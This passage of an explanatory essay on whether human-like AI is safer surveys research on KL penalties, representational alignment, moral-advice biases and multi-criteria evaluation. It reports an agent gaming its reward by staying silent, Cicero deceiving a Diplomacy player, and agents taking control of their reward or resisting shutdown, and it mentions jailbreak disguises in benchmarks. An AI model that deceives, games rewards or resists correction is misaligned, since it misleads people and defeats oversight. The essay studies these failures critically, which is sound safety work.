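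To avoid such results, Christiano would fall back on maximisation. The machine could work out what the person was trying to achieve and pursue that, or it could choose the actions that a human rater says best reproduce the intended behaviour. Either way, the machine again has an objective that could be wrong, which is the problem the copycat was supposed to avoid. Imitation is easier when the machine has the same options as the person, as with Maia, which can play any chess move that a human can.

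### Staying close to a learned imitator

Developers of language models combine imitation with reward maximisation. They train a base model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to adjust it to earn more reward, such as higher ratings for its answers. To stop the model from doing strange things for the reward, they often subtract a penalty for its KL divergence from the base model. This penalty becomes infinite if the model does even one thing the base model would never do.

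But the base model only estimates what people would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes the penalty much less reliable. Suppose an operator never presses a certain button. An imitator trained on a limited record of her actions can't rule out that she would, so it gives the button a probability of 1 per cent. The divergence from the operator to the imitator is only 0.01, so by that measure the imitator is excellent. An agent that copies the imitator perfectly has a divergence of zero from it and presses the button once in a hundred times. Because the operator never presses the button, the divergence from the agent to the operator is infinite.

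An agent with a reason to press the button can do worse. Pressing it every time adds $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats, of KL divergence (nats are the unit when it is calculated with natural logarithms). If the agent's limit for its whole lifetime is 10 nats, this is well within it.

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an idealised imitator that considers every pattern of behaviour a computer program could produce and gives shorter programs more weight. For every program that describes how people act, a slightly longer one describes people acting the same way until some unprecedented event, then doing whatever earns the most reward. The two programs make identical predictions until the event occurs, so no amount of past data can distinguish them. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the imitator must give the second program at least about a millionth of the weight of the first.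 Once the event occurs, an agent can switch to maximising its reward while diverging from the imitator by at most $20\ln 2$, or about 14 nats, however carefully the people in the data behaved.

More training data helps very little. With more data, the simplest event that hasn't yet happened takes more bits to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this number grows extremely slowly. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions even after developers have collected enormous amounts of data.

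The theorem shows that a dangerous policy fits within a modest budget, but not that a real agent would find one. It also relies on an imitator that no computer could run exactly, and it matters for safety only if getting nearly the maximum reward would be harmful. Cohen and colleagues think it often would be, since an agent could get the most reward by taking control of whatever supplies the reward. They defend the idealised imitator as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so if the penalty fails with that imitator, better prediction alone is unlikely to fix it.

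Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance would make matters worse. If that distance were limited to 1 per cent, an agent could still take a catastrophic action with a probability of nearly 1 per cent, even if its imitator were perfect and gave that action zero probability.

### A teacher who learns to say nothing

To test whether real models behave like this, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play the teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and another model scored how positive the student sounded, from 0 to 1. That score was the agent's reward. The agent also had a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats, over a whole 256-token conversation, for departing from what Mixtral would have written as the teacher.

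With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, earning 0.5. Since silent turns are short, the agent could fit many of them into 256 tokens. The first few empty lines used most of the nats. After those, Mixtral itself predicted more empty lines, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. The agents with 10 nats could make only part of this change, but they used nearly all of their budget on it.

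In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 10-nat teachers 84.7 per cent of the time and to the 20-nat teachers 88.7 per cent. A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that Mixtral would do once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers answer "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence even that often. If they are right, the agent was further from people than from the model that imitated them.

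The experiment had only seven training runs, and the researchers discarded one because the agent had learned too little. It also left a step of the argument untested, because the theory is about behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward, and silence is simple whether or not it does. The result is still useful in practice, because it shows that a developer who monitors only the average divergence per token could miss the change in behaviour. When the conversations were longer and the total budget stayed the same, that average fell, but empty replies were at least as common.

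Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator that asks for help. Suppose three equally plausible accounts of a doctor give a 40, 30 and 0 per cent chance that she would prescribe a certain drug. An ordinary imitator would average these to about 23 per cent. The cautious imitator uses the lowest figure for each action, so it never prescribes the drug itself, and it asks a human for help with whatever probability is left over. As long as the true account is among the plausible ones, an agent that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the real doctor as it is to the imitator.

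Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a modern language model. The agent would sometimes have to wait for a person, and it would give up some of the benefits of superhuman ability. In the block-stacking example, the robot could never try stacking slowly, because the person never does, but it could ask for help instead of knocking over the pile.

### When a model sees the same likenesses as people

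Besides copying what people do, a model can share their sense of which things are alike, and there is better evidence that this kind of resemblance helps. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) compared 491 image-recognition models with over 425,000 human ratings of how similar two pictures were, then examined how well the models coped with unfamiliar pictures. The table gives the percentage that each group of five models labelled correctly.

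| Test pictures | Five most human-like models | Five nearest the average | Five least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that usually fool such models | 59.9 | 10.3 | 30.9 |
| Paintings, toys, statues and other renditions | 61.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1 | 26.9 | 38.1 |

The most human-like models did best, but the least human-like ones beat those in the middle. Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted a U-shaped relation of this kind for models that learn a new category from a few examples. In their theory, a teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "Is it more like a cat than a car?" If the student's sense of similarity disagrees with the teacher's on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of such questions, each answer conveys

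$$1+\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits of information. At 10 per cent disagreement that is 0.53 bits, and at 50 per cent it is zero. At 90 per cent it is 0.53 bits again, because a student who knows that she is nearly always wrong can reverse every answer.

The data match this theory only loosely. The theory puts the low point at 50 per cent agreement, whereas the researchers centred their curve on the average model. Models of the same design also tended to cluster. All the models in the BEiT family resembled people very little and learned well from few examples, so part of the U may reflect how developers built the models. Likeness to people explained about a fifth of the variation in how well models learned a category from a single example, which is a lot for one measure. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothes and weaker still for handwritten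 digits, which look nothing like the pictures people had compared.

Comparing existing models can't show whether making a model more human-like improves it. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tested this directly in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). They used a task in which people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. They first adjusted one vision model until it agreed with people on 61.7 per cent of these choices, close to the maximum of 66.7 per cent, which is below 100 because people disagree with one another. They then used that model to judge a huge number of new picture triplets and trained other models to match its judgements.

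The largest change was in broad categories. One of the original models placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, apparently because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After the training, it placed them with other animals. On odd-one-out questions about broad categories, the models agreed with the majority of people 36 to 57 per cent of the time before the training and 66 to 69 per cent afterwards. Guessing would give 33 per cent. After the training, the models agreed with the majority more often than individual people agreed with each other. They were also more uncertain on the questions that people took longest to answer.

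The new models were also better at learning categories from one example each in 32 of 40 comparisons. Every model became more accurate on photographs that usually fool such systems, by up to 9.5 percentage points. This is stronger evidence than the survey of 491 models because Muttenthaler and colleagues changed the representations and measured the effect on the same models.

### Learning what people value

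Robust vision is useful for safety, but a machine that recognises things reliably can still treat them badly. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tests whether a human-like sense of similarity also helps a machine learn values. Suppose a household robot steals a child's sweets and its owner objects. The owner would like the robot to infer that it shouldn't steal money either, without having to try that first. That depends on whether the robot represents the two acts as similar.

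The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay for a taxi. People rated each one from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, honesty and fairness, and other people rated how similar the actions were. Simple learning agents then chose actions and received the human ratings as rewards. Each agent used fixed similarity judgements from one of 20 language models. It practised on 25 actions for 1,000 rounds and then chose among the other 25.

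Agents with a more human-like sense of similarity chose better among the new actions on nine of the ten scales. The correlation between human-likeness and average score was 0.63 for morality and 0.41 for honesty. The exception was the difficulty scale, perhaps because how difficult an action is depends on who is doing it.

During practice, however, the more human-like agents took slightly more actions rated below 50 on four of the scales, including morality. Wynn and colleagues counted these actions as bad, but found that most were just under the cutoff and that severely bad ones were much rarer.

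In a control experiment, one agent judged how similar actions were by the length of their descriptions, so it treated stealing a quarter and wearing a scary costume to a party as nearly the same. While learning morality, it took 594 bad actions in 1,000 rounds, compared with 38 for an agent that used people's similarity ratings. When the researchers rewarded long descriptions instead of moral actions, the agent that compared lengths took 31 bad actions and the other took 72. Each agent's advantage therefore came from how well its representation matched the task.

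These agents were far simpler than a modern chatbot. When Wynn and colleagues gave the same task to nine language models, most averaged less than one bad action, and the correlation between likeness and score fell to 0.1. The models may have been too good at the task for the results to be informative. All the raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States, so a machine that quickly learned their values might still offend people elsewhere.

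### Advice that leans towards doing nothing

Language models learn from people, so they might pick up human faults. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models' moral judgements with people's. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, they gave 13 moral dilemmas to four models and 285 Americans in the first of their four studies, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices. They also posed nine problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

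The models were more altruistic than people on the problems about the common good, but in the dilemmas they were more likely to recommend doing nothing, even when acting would help more people. People have a weaker form of this omission bias, which Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted to copy so that a machine would avoid bad actions. But inaction can also lead to harm. For example, if a model tells an employee to keep quiet about a dangerous product, the product may still hurt somebody.

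The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, a second bias that people did not share. A model might say no to both "Should I tell my friend?" and "Should I keep this from my friend?", which leaves the user with no advice. Both biases reappeared in a study with 474 new participants and in another that used everyday disputes from Reddit.

The fourth study suggests that resemblance to people alone doesn't explain these faults. It compared three versions of the language model Llama 3.1. The version that its developer had trained as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The original version, which had only learned to predict text, didn't show them, and neither did Centaur, which had learned from psychology experiments. Maximilian Maier, who co-wrote the study, told Dolan that the biases came from training the model towards what the company and its users regarded as good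 behaviour for a chatbot.

That training gives the model a persona, a consistent character such as a polite and careful assistant. The chatbot probably sounds more like a considerate person than Centaur does, but its moral choices were less like people's. A developer who wants a human-like persona therefore has to specify which human trait it should have and test for it. Users who rate answers one at a time can't see that the model would also have answered "no" to the opposite question.

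Single comparisons of this kind are fragile. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier claims about how far models agree with people do not hold up. Cheung and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they deliberately reworded their dilemmas and found the same biases across several models and kinds of prompt. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that removing a bias may not be enough to improve a model's decisions.

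### Cicero and the broken promise

Human faults can be harder to avoid when they help people succeed. In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, an AI system that played the board game Diplomacy. Seven players negotiate in private, then all move at once, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. As with the AI cooks in Overcooked, an agent that practises only with copies of itself can make a poor partner for people. Meta therefore penalised Cicero's planner for KL divergence from a model of human play.

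Over 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the average of the human players and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Meta had trained it to write messages that matched the moves it was planning, and described it as largely honest.

Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in a 2023 survey of deception by AI systems. They described a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. Cicero then promised to help England if anyone invaded there, and told Germany that England had been fooled. Meta's researchers had said that Cicero might break a promise because its plan had changed since it made the promise. That can explain some betrayals, but it explains this one poorly if Park and colleagues have the order of the messages right.

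Whether Cicero meant to deceive England depends partly on what it means for a program to intend something, but England would have been misled either way. Human Diplomacy players often lie, so a penalty for playing unlike them can't be relied on to prevent lying.

### Which resemblances helped

The clearest benefits came from giving models a human-like sense of similarity. Vision models became more accurate on unfamiliar pictures, and simple agents learned people's values with fewer serious mistakes. In both cases people had determined the right answers, by naming the objects in the pictures and rating the actions. Sucholutsky and Griffiths expect no such benefit in areas like drug design or protein folding, where a model needs to match the laws of physics and human intuitions may hinder it. Ying and colleagues likewise say that copying human errors may be counterproductive in mathematics,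 while on questions of humour or moral permissibility the range of answers people give may be the only standard.

Behaving more like people had more mixed results. It made Cicero a better ally and player, but not reliably honest. Centaur avoided two biases that the chatbot version of Llama had, but those two biases are a narrow test of moral judgement. The chatbot's reluctance to act is the best example here of an exaggerated human fault, and it seems to have come from rewarding answers that people liked, not from copying what people do.

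Most of this evidence comes from systems with roughly the right objective. If someone reversed the honesty ratings, a human-like sense of similarity would help the agents learn dishonesty just as quickly. The silent teacher experiment is the only one here with a clearly wrong reward, and staying close to an imitation of people did not stop the agent from pursuing that reward.

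## By what criteria should a human-like system be judged?

Resembling people helped some systems and not others, so a developer can't use a measure of human-likeness to determine whether a system is safe. Suppose one AI hospital assistant gives the same answer as a doctor in 999 cases out of 1,000, and deletes a patient's records in the remaining case. Another gives the doctor's answer in 800 cases and asks for help in the other 200. The first scores 99.9 per cent for likeness and the second 80 per cent, but most hospitals would prefer the second.

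Even an exact measure of human-likeness would be an inadequate criterion on its own, because some human behaviour is harmful. A program that copied a fraudster perfectly would get the highest score. The score also depends on which kind of likeness the developer measures.

Mineault and colleagues divide technical safety into three parts, following a 2018 DeepMind framework. Robustness means a system responds safely to unexpected inputs, specification means it does what people intended, and assurance means people can verify that it works as it should. Human-likeness isn't one of the three, although Mineault and colleagues hope that studying the brain will help with all of them.

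### Seven criteria

A developer can learn more by scoring a system separately on each thing that matters.

| Criterion | What it covers | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness, at a stated level | Similarity to people in limits, process, representations or behaviour | For behaviour, compare the spread of the system's answers with the spread of people's |
| Legibility | How easily people can follow its reasoning or intentions | Ask people who didn't build it to say what it is trying to do and why, and count how often they are right |
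| Task performance | How well it does its job | Count correct results on ordinary cases |
| Robustness | Whether it works, or fails safely, in unfamiliar situations | Use kinds of cases that were missing from its training, and check that its confidence falls when its accuracy does |
| Harm avoidance | How often it does harm, and how serious the harm is | Run simulations in which a harmful action would earn it more reward |
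| Acceptance of correction | Whether it lets people stop, correct or retrain it | Interrupt it at random moments, and check whether it acts differently when it expects an interruption |
| Cost | Money, computation, energy and staff time | Divide the total by the number of completed tasks, counting the time people spend checking its work |

Testing whether a system's reasoning is legible requires human readers. Having another language model read it could save a developer money, but would show only that a machine can follow the reasoning.

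Accepting correction is a separate criterion from avoiding harm because a system can behave well and still resist being switched off. That resistance does no damage until someone discovers that the system's objective was wrong, when it becomes a serious obstacle to correcting the system.

Harm avoidance is the hardest to measure, since the worst harms may be rare. If a system causes serious harm in a fraction $p$ of cases, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95 per cent sure that the true rate is below $p$, a tester therefore needs about

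$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

tests without a single failure. A hundred clean tests rule out a rate above about 3 per cent, but a hospital that can tolerate only one disaster in 10,000 cases would need 30,000. Testers can do better by concentrating on situations where harm is likely, though they first have to think of those situations.

Ying and colleagues suggest measuring likeness in behaviour by comparing whole distributions of answers, using KL divergence or the Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance is how far, on average, one set of answers would have to move along the scale to match the other. Suppose half of a group rates a joke at 20 out of 100 and the other half rates it at 80. A model that always gives 50 has the right average, but its distance from the group is 30 points. A model that gives 25 half the time and 85 the other half has a distance of only 5, even though its average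 is wrong. KL divergence would be infinite for the second model unless the researchers first grouped nearby ratings.

A model may perfectly match the distribution of a group's answers without resembling anyone in the group. People who judge one moral question by its consequences tend to judge the next one that way too. A model that switches moral philosophies from question to question could reproduce that distribution for every question while being less consistent than any person. Ying and colleagues therefore also want tests of whether a model can consistently simulate a particular individual.

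Developers might also want to score how human a system sounds. Díaz and colleagues found no standardised way to evaluate human-sounding features, and say the harm these features do is still hard to measure.

### Do people agree with the answer key?

Many tests of "human-like" ability in AI never compare the machine with people. Their designers write questions, choose one correct answer to each, and count how often a model gives it. Ying and colleagues tested whether people would choose the same answers, using 30 questions from each of nine such benchmarks, on subjects including irony, dark humour, moral permissibility and what other people believe. The 117 participants, recruited online, gave 2,685 responses. Instead of choosing from several answers, each participant set a slider between 0 and 100 and then reported their confidence.

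On average, participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7 per cent of the time. Agreement was 88 per cent on simple ethical questions, 72 per cent on moral permissibility, and 45 per cent on whether a remark is supportive, which is worse than guessing. The answer key called the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive, but participants rated its supportiveness at 69.4 out of 100 on average. A model that always gave the official answer would get a perfect score but disagree with participants in about three responses out of ten.

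The study had only about ten responses to each question, so the figures for single questions are rough. Disagreement with the key also doesn't prove that the key is wrong. Ying and colleagues point out that people may give different answers because a case is ambiguous or because they understood the question differently, and we learn about human judgement only from the first kind of variation. But either problem makes a benchmark a poor measure of likeness.

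They make five recommendations:

1. **Use data from people.** Compare the machine with what people really answer, and ask enough of them for the results to be reliable.
2. **Keep the whole spread of answers.** Taking a majority vote hides the views of minorities.
3. **Record degrees of belief.** Many participants chose ratings near the middle of the scale and were highly confident in them, so a yes-or-no answer would have misrepresented what they thought.
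4. **Start from a theory of the ability.** Benchmarks for theory of mind often rely on a single test, in which a child has to realise that somebody holds a false belief. One review found 220 tasks and measures of theory of mind. Language models have also probably seen the famous test, with its answer, in their training data.
5. **Use richer tasks.** Real situations are ambiguous, and people have to combine language, perception, planning and social knowledge to deal with them.

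The second and third recommendations are easy to confuse. In 2015, people online disagreed about a photograph of a dress, which some saw as blue and black and others as white and gold, but each person was sure of what they saw. A model that gave each answer half the time might match the group's answers, but a model that said it was unsure would match almost nobody.

These recommendations apply to tests of human-likeness, but Ying and colleagues don't think every system needs to pass one, since copying people's errors may be counterproductive where a correct answer exists. They are less certain whether systems should copy human biases in general. Racial prejudice should clearly be left out, but some mental shortcuts help people make decisions, and a machine that predicts people has to account for both.

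### Comparing three systems

Even with separate scores, someone still has to choose a system. Suppose three systems have the following invented scores, from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The table leaves out the other criteria to keep the sums short.

| System | Likeness | Legibility | Performance | Harm avoidance | Average of all four | Average without likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
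| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

A *Pareto comparison* rules out a system only if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This rule is hard to dispute, since nobody who cares about those criteria has a reason to prefer the system it rules out. But it rules out none of the three systems here, because A is the most human-like and legible, C performs best and does the least harm, and B beats A on harm avoidance and C on legibility.

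A *weighted sum* always gives a ranking. The developer gives each criterion $i$ a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and calculates

$$S = \sum_i w_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the system's score on that criterion. With equal weights, A wins, although it has by far the worst record on harm. If the developer drops likeness, A comes last and B and C tie. If likeness has a weight $w$ and the other three criteria share the rest equally, A wins whenever $w$ is more than 0.2. The choice between the most dangerous system and a much safer one thus depends on whether likeness counts for slightly more or slightly less than a fifth of the total, and few people could defend either figure.

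The third method is to set *minimum thresholds*. If every system must score at least 0.6 for legibility and 0.7 for harm avoidance, A fails on harm avoidance, C fails on legibility, and only B is left. High marks elsewhere can't make up for a failure. This suits harm avoidance better than a sum does, because a system's other strengths don't undo the harm it causes.

Thresholds are crude near the cutoff, since a system scoring 0.69 fails and one scoring 0.70 passes even if the difference is measurement error. A careful developer would require the lower end of the estimated range to pass, which gives an incentive to run more tests. If several systems pass, the developer can choose among them by performance and cost. If none passes, it may be right to use none of them.

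### When should likeness count?

People who want human-like AI for safety mostly want it because they expect it to be legible, predictable or harmless. If they are right, those benefits will show up in the scores for legibility and harm avoidance. Giving marks for likeness as well, which is how System A came first, then counts the same benefits twice. If they are wrong, it gives marks for benefits that don't exist.

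Making a system more human-like can still help improve its other scores. Ying and colleagues describe work by Peterson and colleagues, who trained image classifiers on the full range of labels that people gave each picture instead of only the most popular one. The classifiers handled unfamiliar pictures better and were harder to fool with adversarial examples. This is a reason to train classifiers on human uncertainty, and the improvement should be counted under robustness.

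Because nobody can test everything, a defender of likeness might argue that a system resembling people is more likely to behave acceptably in untested cases. This argument has some force when the developer can say which resemblance matters and why, as with the vision models that learned to group lizards with animals. It is much weaker for an overall likeness score, which may be high because of irrelevant resemblances, such as making familiar jokes. Even a well-chosen resemblance should affect only how much further testing a system needs, not excuse a bad result in a test it has already taken.

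Likeness counts in its own right when the purpose is to simulate people. Ying and colleagues mention using simulated people to try out a psychology study before running it, test products, and rehearse difficult conversations. A city might, for example, simulate how its residents would evacuate during a flood. Simulated residents who all took the best route at the first warning would be useless, because real residents wait too long, follow their neighbours and go back for pets. The simulation has to reproduce these errors to be correct, so the city could reasonably require a likeness of 0.8, which only system A reaches.

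A's low score for harm avoidance may not matter in such a simulation, as long as the simulated residents can't affect anything outside it. It would matter if the city later used the same system to direct traffic.

### The case for multi-objective alignment

Designers face the same choice between sums and thresholds when they decide what to train a system to do. In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) looked at ethical, legal and safety-based proposals for constraining AI and found that all of them require a machine to consider several factors that may conflict. They accept that a utility function can represent each proposal, but argue that the usual method of maximising expected utility handles such conflicts badly. They propose giving the machine a separate utility for each factor and a non-linear rule for choosing between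 actions, meaning a rule that does more than add up weighted scores.

The rule for combining criteria can change which behavior is selected. Suppose an assistant can respond to a risky request in three ways. Obeying scores 1 for usefulness and 0 for harm avoidance, refusing scores 0 and 1, and doing a limited version of the job scores 0.45 on both. If usefulness has weight $w$ and harm avoidance has weight $1-w$, the weighted scores are $w$ for obeying, $1-w$ for refusing, and 0.45 for the limited job. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects the limited job. A rule that requires at least 0.4 on both criteria does select it.

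The rule has to apply to each request. An assistant that tossed a coin to decide whether to obey or refuse would average 0.5 on both criteria. That is a better score than the limited job gets, but the assistant would still do the full dangerous version half the time.

*A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* describes a common non-linear rule in reinforcement learning (RL), which is to reach a minimum level on one objective while maximising another. Designers can use this rule to include several of the seven criteria in training. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) connects multi-objective methods with work on safety, fairness and explainability, since each adds something to the agent's main reward.

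Separate scores for each criterion are worth keeping even if they are combined into a single reward. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in 2021 that maximising reward could account for all intelligence, natural and artificial. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that the mistake was to assume that the reward could be a single number. Even a threshold rule produces one number in the end, for example by giving an action its usefulness score if it is safe enough and a huge penalty if it isn't. But a supervisor who sees only 0.70 can't tell whether a system is mediocre at everything or excellent and dangerous, and can't tighten the standard for harm without recalculating the whole reward.

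More recent work applies the idea to language models. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that designers often specify rewards incorrectly, and argues that separate objectives may produce behaviour that is difficult or impossible to get from one. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) blames single rewards for the alignment tax, where training a model to be safer makes it worse at reasoning or less helpful. It describes a shift towards finding the Pareto set, the options in which no objective can improve without making another worse. This can remove needless losses, but if safety and helpfulness do conflict in some cases, someone will still have to decide how much of one to give up for the other when choosing within this set.

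### Objectives with a sufficient level

For some objectives, more is better only up to a point. A body needs to be warm, but not as warm as possible, and it keeps its temperature within a narrow range by a process called homeostasis. A designer can write such an objective as

$$u(x) = -(x-x^{*})^2,$$

where $x$ is the current level and $x^{*}$ is the target. Being 10 above the target then costs 100 points, the same as being 10 below it.

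The blog post *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* argues that homeostatic objectives would help with alignment and safety. A machine that has enough of something has less reason to go to extremes to get more. In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024) wrote that safety research on reinforcement learning had neglected homeostasis, diminishing returns and sustainability, and introduced benchmarks for them.

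Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) ran similar tests in *BioBlue* on two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. One test required a model to keep a level close to 100 for 100 steps by choosing how much to consume at each step, while random changes pushed the level up or down. Both models mostly succeeded. When they had to maintain two levels, they often kept one near its target and drove the other far above it.

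In the most extreme published run, GPT-4o mini started well, but from step 31 it increased its consumption of the second resource by 5 at almost every step, from 15 to 325. By the end, the first resource's level was 3 above its target and the second's was 10,978 above. In another run, the same model kept both levels under control for about 40 steps before consuming too much, so a short test would have missed the problem.

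In a different test, two totals could grow without limit but with diminishing returns, so the best strategy was to balance them. Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into one of them from step 11 on and finished with 1,076 and 154. Explicitly telling the models to keep a balance helped but didn't stop the failures.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that training on weighted sums is part of the cause. If a model's reward is the plain sum of the two totals, 1,076 and 154 earn the same reward as 615 and 615. If the reward is the sum of their logarithms, the uneven result scores 12.0 and the even one 12.8, so the reward favors the even result. They also suggest that the models were continuing the pattern of their own recent actions. That seems at least as likely for the run with 15, 20, 25 and so on, because a text predictor would be expected to continue such a sequence. Their experiments don't distinguish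 between these explanations. They published examples of failures rather than overall failure rates, and both models are now old and were never among the most capable.

A sufficient level is also useful in judging systems. The developer of A, B and C could stop giving marks for legibility above 0.6 and harm avoidance above 0.7. The combined score on those two criteria would then be 0.9 for A, 1.3 for B and 1.1 for C. Unlike strict thresholds, this method ranks the systems even when all of them fall short, and A's extra legibility no longer offsets its harm.

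An objective can be wrong even if it sets a level that counts as enough. A thief who wants exactly £10,000 is less dangerous than one who wants all the money in the bank, but still steals. A machine might also go to extremes to make sure it meets its target, for example by taking over the power supply so that nobody can turn off the heating.

### Who sets the minimums?

One objection to thresholds is that whoever chooses the numbers can choose the result. In the three-system example, a minimum of 0.85 for performance leaves only C, and a minimum of 0.8 for likeness leaves only A, so a developer who sets the minimums after seeing the results can pick any winner. A weighted sum gives the developer the same freedom and makes it harder to notice. The remedy is to publish the minimums before testing begins and to let people other than the developer help set them. For a clinic's assistant, those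 people would include patients and a regulator. They won't all agree, and a majority vote could overlook the patients most at risk. The right minimums will also differ between uses, since a chess program hardly needs one for harm avoidance.

The criteria also overlap. A system that explains itself clearly may score well on legibility, acceptance of correction and likeness because of that one trait, which a weighted sum would then count three times. Thresholds are less affected, because passing the same test twice adds no more to the result than passing it once. However, redundant tests make a good system more likely to be rejected. If two tests of the same trait each wrongly fail a good system 10 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the system will fail at least one of them 19 per cent of the time. Developers should therefore check which measures rise and fall together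 and merge those that add nothing. They should also avoid using one AI model to grade every criterion, because its blind spots would affect all the scores.

The most serious objection is that a developer, or a system in training, can learn to get good scores without becoming any better. Using several scores makes this harder but not impossible. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) faced this problem directly because it used an AI system to search for fixes to known faults in models, and such a search will exploit any weakness in the scoring. For each fault, the search tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks from different sources. The benchmarks for harmful requests disguised them by using a string of characters designed to confuse the model, asking it to play a role, or rewording the request. A trick that worked against only one disguise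 would not raise all the scores. The researchers also kept one benchmark out of the search, and separately tested general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following to check that a fix hadn't made the model worse in other ways.

The same precautions would work for the seven criteria, although a hidden test is useful only while it stays hidden. If a developer keeps adjusting a system until it passes, the test gradually becomes another target to optimize for.

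A list of seven criteria is certainly incomplete, and no set of tests can cover a criterion that nobody thought to include. The mathematical model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) starts from the premise that people care about more features of the world than they can list for a machine. Acceptance of correction is therefore a special criterion, because people who can still stop and change a system have a chance to fix whatever the other six left out. A system that scores well on everything else but resists correction should therefore fail, however human it seems.
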